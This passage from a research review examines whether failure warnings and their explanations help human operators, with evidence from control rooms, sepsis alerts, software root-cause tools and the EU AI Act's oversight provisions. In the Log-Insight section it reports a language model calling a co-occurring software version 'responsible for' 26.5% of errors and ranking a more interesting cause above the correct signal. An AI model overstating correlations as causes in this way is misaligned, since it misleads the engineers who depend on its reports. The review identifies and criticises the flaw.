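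Experience with false alarms also changes how people respond. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If an operator responded to 16% of the warnings in the table and couldn't tell which were right, they would act on only about three of the 20 failures, even though the program detects 90% of them.

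Responding to every warning can make outcomes worse. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted an agent in a simulated household, interrupting helped only if the chance of failure exceeded 82%. At a 16% chance of failure, it would ruin many more runs than it rescued.

Showing operators the estimated probability of failure can help, because a simple warning hides differences in risk between runs. Suppose 16 of the 116 runs with warnings have a 70% risk of failure and the other 100 have a risk of about 7%. An operator can then begin with the 16, which include about 11 of the 18 failures. This works only if the estimates are accurate, so that about 70% of the runs with a 70% estimate fail.

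People also have to pay attention to the certainty figure. In the music experiment, 13 people could see how certain the program was about each song, but only two mentioned it. Operators might take more interest, because a system failure can do more harm than an unwanted song. The underwater-vehicle professionals saw confidence labels in all three versions of the explanations, so that study can't show whether the labels helped.

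### What an explanation must add

To help an operator tell the 18 right warnings from the 98 false ones, an explanation has to point to something that differs between them. The table shows what happens when the operator checks the cause it names:

| Cause named | Present when the warning is right | Present when it is false | Risk if the cause is present | Risk if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
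| Whatever triggered the warning | 100% | 100% | 16% | – |
| A condition common in good runs | 90% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| A condition rare in good runs | 90% | 10% | 62% | 2% |

The first row describes an explanation that only repeats what the program already used to issue the warning. It may be faithful and convincing, but it can't help the operator tell right warnings from false ones, because it is equally true of both. In the third row, the check leaves the operator with 26 warnings, of which about 16 are right. The other 90 runs are no riskier than an average run.

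The operator therefore has to contribute information that the program lacks. In the database example, if the program has the log warning but not the schema's version, the most useful message is an instruction to look up the version. If the program already has the version, the operator needs other evidence, such as whether a colleague is changing the database.

If the remedy is quick and harmless, like the cube-stacking robot's corrections, the operator can apply it after all 116 warnings without working out which are false alarms, and the explanation should include this advice. But the operator needs a quick way to check the cause before stopping the run or calling in a colleague.

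## Evidence from workplaces: control rooms, hospitals and software operations

People in an experiment usually have one warning to deal with and nothing else to do. At work, warnings interrupt other tasks, and the people who get them may have information about the plant, the patient or the software that the warning system lacks. Researchers have recorded what these people did and what happened next, interviewed them about their experience, and asked them what they would prefer. Only records of what happened next can show that a warning helped. Most of the warnings in these studies came from correlational systems, which recognise patterns that tend to accompany trouble but do not model its causes.

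### Control rooms: tracing an alarm in both directions

One failing pump in a chemical plant can set off dozens of alarms as each disturbance causes the next. Engineers call this an alarm flood when the alarms come faster than the operator can deal with them. Multilevel flow modelling (MFM) is a method for working out which alarms point to causes and which to consequences. According to *What is Multilevel Flow Modelling?*, from the Technical University of Denmark, MFM's main purpose is to help plant operators diagnose malfunctions and plan a response.

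An MFM model describes what the parts of a plant are for. It represents the plant's goals and the flows of material and energy that serve them, using a few basic functions such as supplying, transporting and storing. Links between the functions show how a change in one affects the others. These links make the model causal, but it is qualitative. It describes a flow as low, normal or high and doesn't include probabilities.

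Suppose a pump moves cooling water from a reservoir to a tank, and the water flows from there to a reactor. An alarm reports that the tank is low. In this invented case, the program would reason as follows:

1. Work backwards. Either too little water is coming in or too much is going out. Too little could come in because the pump has slowed or the reservoir is low.
2. Compare these causes with other measurements. If the reservoir is full and the flow from the pump is weak, suspect the pump.
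3. Work forwards. A low tank sends less water to the reactor, so the reactor will get hotter.
4. If a high-temperature alarm then sounds, list it as a consequence of the pump fault and not as a separate problem.

The operator learns where to look and what to expect, but the model can't show how likely the reactor is to overheat or how much a remedy would lower that probability.

Engineers have compared the causes that MFM infers with experts' statements, with simulations and with faults staged in a pilot plant. These comparisons test the model's accuracy. To test whether the method helps operators, researchers would have to measure whether people who see the inferred causes restore the plant sooner than people who see only the alarms. Other causal methods were also slow to reach the control room. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) notes that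 researchers had used Bayesian networks to find indirect causal links in alarm records, but not to help operators troubleshoot in real time.

Experiments in simulated control rooms have tested other kinds of support, with mixed results. A display that predicted when critical alarms would sound helped people reach a diagnosis faster, but not more accurately. That is plausible, since the prediction lets an operator start earlier but gives no information about the alarm's cause. In another simulation, recommendations from an AI system improved performance and reduced workload, but there were signs that people who relied on them too much became less aware of what the plant was doing.

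What counts as a good response also depends on what the operator can do. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared several kinds of support in three simulated emergencies. In one, the fault was in the cooling water, and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. The researchers therefore judged the control-room operator by whether the plant neither shut down nor overheated its reactor before the test ended at the 18th minute, not by how quickly the operator restored the plant. An explanation that named the fault would not have let this operator repair it, but would have shown whom to call.

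A trial in a working plant produced weaker evidence. *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, a 2014 trade-press article in Chemical Processing, reports that many operators preferred an alternative alarm display, but this doesn't show that the display helps them find the cause of an alarm flood sooner.

### Hospitals: sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Many hospitals use software that alerts staff, based on correlations, when a patient's measurements cross set limits or resemble those of earlier patients with sepsis.

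Some systems also list the measurements that contributed most to a patient's score. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, says such lists may help staff judge whether a model is responding to plausible physiology or to an error in the data, but do not establish causes. High blood lactate can raise the score because sepsis tends to raise lactate. The high lactate is a symptom, like the warning in the database agent's log, and lowering it would not by itself cure the infection.

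The same review describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and others who direct treatment) assessed 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers reported that an alert had changed a patient's care. These reports of actions are better evidence than preferences, but they don't show whether the changes helped the patients.

Interviews help explain why so few alerts led to changes. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned patients whom colleagues were already evaluating for sepsis. They also wanted to review the patient's data before deciding, and complained that they had to leave the alert to do so. For these clinicians, an alert that gave direct access to the relevant data might have been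 more useful than one with a better-written reason.

A survey of 80 trainee doctors, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, covered an alert and an accompanying tool called the sepsis advisor. Forty-two trainees found neither helpful and 13 found both helpful. Another 20 found only the advisor helpful, and five only the alert. The 67 who found at least one of the tools unhelpful gave these reasons:

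| Reason | Share of the 67 trainees |
|---|---|
| Alerts often concerned patients who clearly did not have sepsis | 75% |
| Patients with sepsis already had the right orders in place | 69% |
| There were too many alerts | 67% |
| The alert interrupted them as they opened a patient's record | 51% |
| The tool was too cumbersome | 30% |

A clearer explanation would do little about most of these complaints. A doctor who has already ordered treatment learns nothing new from an accurate account of why the patient is at risk, so the hospital would do better to suppress the alert once the orders are in place. For patients who clearly don't have sepsis, a reason could help the doctor dismiss the alert faster, but it would be better not to send it.

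Less experienced staff seem to benefit more from alerts. In interviews for *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, junior staff in England said that alerts gave them the confidence to investigate why the system had triggered and, if necessary, to call a senior colleague. Senior staff used alerts mainly as reminders when they had many patients to watch. These findings match the robot experiments, in which explanations helped novices. They also suggest that a hospital may need two versions of a message, one that gives junior nurses the reasons for the alert and one that gives consultants a short prompt.

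Interviews and surveys can't establish whether staff read the reasons attached to an alert, or whether patients do better because of those reasons. To find out, a hospital would need to show alerts with reasons on some wards and without them on others, log which staff opened the reasons, and compare treatment times and deaths between the two groups of wards.

### Software operations: reports that engineers can check

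When an online service breaks, an on-call engineer has to find the cause quickly. Large services consist of hundreds or thousands of small programs, called microservices, that depend on one another, so a fault in one soon causes errors in many others.

*Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Huawei that writes reports on the likely causes of incidents. A single half-hour incident can produce over two million log entries, far more than the company's language model can process at once. The system therefore sorts a sample of the entries into errors and successes and looks for values that are more than three times as common among the errors. It passes these values and their exact percentages to the language model, which writes a ranked list of possible causes. In tests on 11 past incidents, each analysed ten times, the right cause was among the first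 three listed in over 90% of runs.

At first, engineers hesitated to act on machine-written summaries during an outage. Each report now has a section with the log patterns and percentages behind it, which an engineer can check against the database in under 30 seconds. In their feedback, engineers said this was the main reason they came to use the system. Their account fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easy to check. But this evidence is only the engineers' own account, and Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues do not report whether engineers repaired faults sooner or rejected more wrong diagnoses.

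The percentages are correlational, but the written report can make them sound causal. In one incident, a certain version of the client software appeared in 26.5% of the error entries and in none of the successful ones. The language model wrote that this version was "responsible for" 26.5% of errors. The same incident involved a group of failing host machines. If the clients with that version were all connecting to those machines, replacing the version would not have prevented the errors. The evidence section showed engineers only that the version and the errors occurred together.

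The language model also sometimes ranked the causes badly. In several incidents, the earlier stages had found the right signal, but the model gave more prominence to a more interesting explanation. To prevent this, the researchers are testing a second language model that checks the ranking against the statistics.

### Software operations: causal graphs

Other systems for engineers do use causal graphs. In *MetaRCA*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one from monitoring data, a language model's suggestions, and 563 failure reports by engineers at the telecoms company China Unicom. Its arrows connect types of component, so a single arrow can show that a slow database slows any service that calls it. When something fails, the program applies the general graph to the affected services, removes arrows that the current measurements don't support, and ranks the possible causes.

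In tests on 59 real failures at China Unicom, the program ranked the right service first in 66% of cases, compared with 38% for the best alternative. Without the step that removes arrows, the share of cases with the right service among the first three fell from 88% to 63%. In one incident from August 2025, a surge of transactions had also slowed a database slightly. Many methods would have identified the database as the cause because of an arrow leading from it, but the program removed that arrow and traced the fault to the surge.

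Liang and colleagues point out that accuracy and computing time are only proxies for repair time, which is what matters. They tested the program's rankings without having engineers use them. An accurate ranking might not shorten a repair if the engineer already suspects the right service or ignores the ranking.

A causal graph can also make a diagnosis easier to audit. In *EvoCause* (2026), the nodes of the graph are types of alarm. When alarms sound, the program labels an alarm a root cause if no arrow leads to it from another alarm that has sounded. An operator can trace each diagnosis to specific arrows, and a record shows whether each arrow came from the original data analysis or from a later edit by a language model. But if the real cause doesn't trigger an alarm, the program will label one of its effects as the root cause. The operator also still has to judge whether the arrows represent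 causes.

Another system, *JustDiag!* (2026), shows the evidence, alternative causes and uncertainty along with its answer, but its developers warn that engineers could still trust it too much.

### Software operations: repair times

The best evidence on repair times comes from Meta. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which engineers turn their instructions for investigating a problem into programs. When an alert fires, the right program runs automatically, and its findings appear on the alert page. They may show that the errors come from one region or began with a particular code change. More than 300 teams use the platform, which runs about 50,000 analyses a day. The programs contain engineers' knowledge of what to check, and many search for correlations, but the platform has no causal model.

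Over more than a year, Meta's engineers resolved incidents 20% faster on average when they used DrP than when they didn't. The comparison covered thousands of incidents, all serious enough to require a formal review. But Meta did not assign incidents to DrP at random. Engineers can write a program only for a problem they expect, and familiar problems are probably quicker to solve even without one. This could distort the comparison, as the size of the stones did in the kidney-stone data.

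Somani and colleagues also compared each of eight teams with itself before and after it adopted DrP, so lasting differences between teams don't affect the result. Six of the teams cut their average repair time by 58 to 84%, one of them from 772 hours to 139. However, a team that adopts DrP may also improve its monitoring in the same period, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The paper concludes that teams with at least ten of these programs consistently achieved large reductions, but its figures don't support this. A team with 12 programs improved by only 7%. Another, with 23 programs, went from 44.3 hours to 28.4, a 36% reduction that the paper reports as 56%.

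Explanations might account for little of the improvement, even if DrP caused all of it. The platform also runs queries that engineers would otherwise run by hand, and it can prepare a fix. In three test scenarios, it reduced the number of steps an engineer had to take by a factor of 4 to 20. Meta could isolate the effect of the explanation by showing some engineers only the suspected component and others the reasons as well.

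### What operators say they want

*From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (2025) describes a year that Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues spent with engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson, developing a tool that finds unusual patterns in detailed records of how software runs. The engineers had trouble fitting the analysis into their work and trusting results they couldn't check, whereas the researchers had expected them to want more automation. The engineers also thought about problems in terms such as "the application becomes slow", while existing tools gave them correlation coefficients and anomaly scores.

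In a survey of 40 practitioners and academics, 77.5% valued the quality and trustworthiness of results more than technical sophistication, and 67.5% preferred partly automated analysis that left the user in control. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and asked them to pass the survey on, so the percentages may not represent engineers in general.

Hospital staff want similar things. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* reports interviews with 15 doctors, nurses and other clinicians about what supporting information should accompany a prediction and how an alert should reach them. Thirteen of the 15 were aged 25 to 34, so the views of older staff are largely missing. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of research on staff views, lists false alarms and a lack of transparency among the reasons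 for poor acceptance. Staff valued a prediction more when the patient's data were hard to interpret, or when the alert came with a specific action to take.

A study of a medical robot shows how easily a preference can turn into a stronger claim. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people fetched items from a hospital emergency trolley that gave directions with speech and lights. An experimenter beside the trolley seemed only to be supervising, but secretly controlled it and made it fail, for instance by pointing to the wrong drawer. Afterwards, people chose how they would have liked it to respond. The paper reports that 63.9% of users prefer "verbal transparency".

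That figure is a share of choices, not users, because people could choose several responses after each failure. Of the 674 choices, 431 (63.9%) were for something the robot would say. Most of these were not explanations. The most popular was the robot asking for clarification, with 74 choices, followed by the robot correcting itself and admitting the mistake, with 59. Only 42 choices, about 6% of the total, were for the robot describing its state, such as by saying it was recalibrating.

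Even the share for speech is uncertain. One passage says the surveys for the first 102 trials offered only spoken responses, but another says every survey covered both spoken and non-verbal responses. One table lists 219 choices of non-verbal responses after failures, while another, which includes more trials, lists only 10. Twenty-nine participants were members of the public and 12 were healthcare workers, and none was treating a patient at the time.

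Batra and colleagues acknowledge that people may not prefer what works best, and they did not test whether the preferred responses helped people find the right item. In the property experiment described earlier, people preferred summaries but wrote better critiques after reading the details in steps.

Meta has both survey answers and repair-time records for DrP. More than 80% of developers said that it reduces repair times, and the records, as far as they can be trusted, also show shorter times. But the survey alone would not distinguish a team that gained 7% from one that gained 84%. Only stated preferences support the checkable evidence at Huawei and the user control that engineers wanted in the Ericsson survey.

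### People who supervise AI agents

The people in these studies supervised plants, patients and software services, not AI agents. The engineers at Huawei came closest to supervising an AI agent, because they judged diagnoses written by a language model. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested their company's causal model with AI agents that diagnose software faults. In a demonstration system with deliberately introduced faults, the causal model raised the agents' accuracy from 75% to 100% and cut the time to a diagnosis by 63%. But the model informed the agents, so the results don't show whether it would help a person supervise them better. The experiments in *Human Interventions as Labels* don't show this either, because a program stood in for the supervisor.

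These studies therefore do not show how people at work respond when they are warned that an agent will probably fail and told why. A company that runs agents could test this by showing the predicted cause for a random half of the warnings and recording whether the operator stopped the run, changed its conditions or let it continue. It would also have to let some runs with warnings continue in a safe copy of the system, because otherwise it would not know which of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

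### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, information that helps users explain its output.

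Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

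Neither article requires a causal model or a test of whether operators understand the explanations. But an operator who reads "responsible for 26.5% of errors" as a reason to replace the software may be misinterpreting the output. A provider would have trouble discovering this without asking operators what they would do.

The word "interpret" in the Act combines two demands, that an explanation be meaningful and that it be accurate. The voluntary NIST principles by Phillips and colleagues treat these separately. The sentence about the software version is easy to understand, but it misstates what the statistics show. A full list of the percentages would be accurate and useful to an engineer at Huawei, but it would mean little to a customer whose service had failed.

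Another of the principles is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. For failure predictions, this supports telling operators when a run is unlike the runs used to estimate the model's probabilities.
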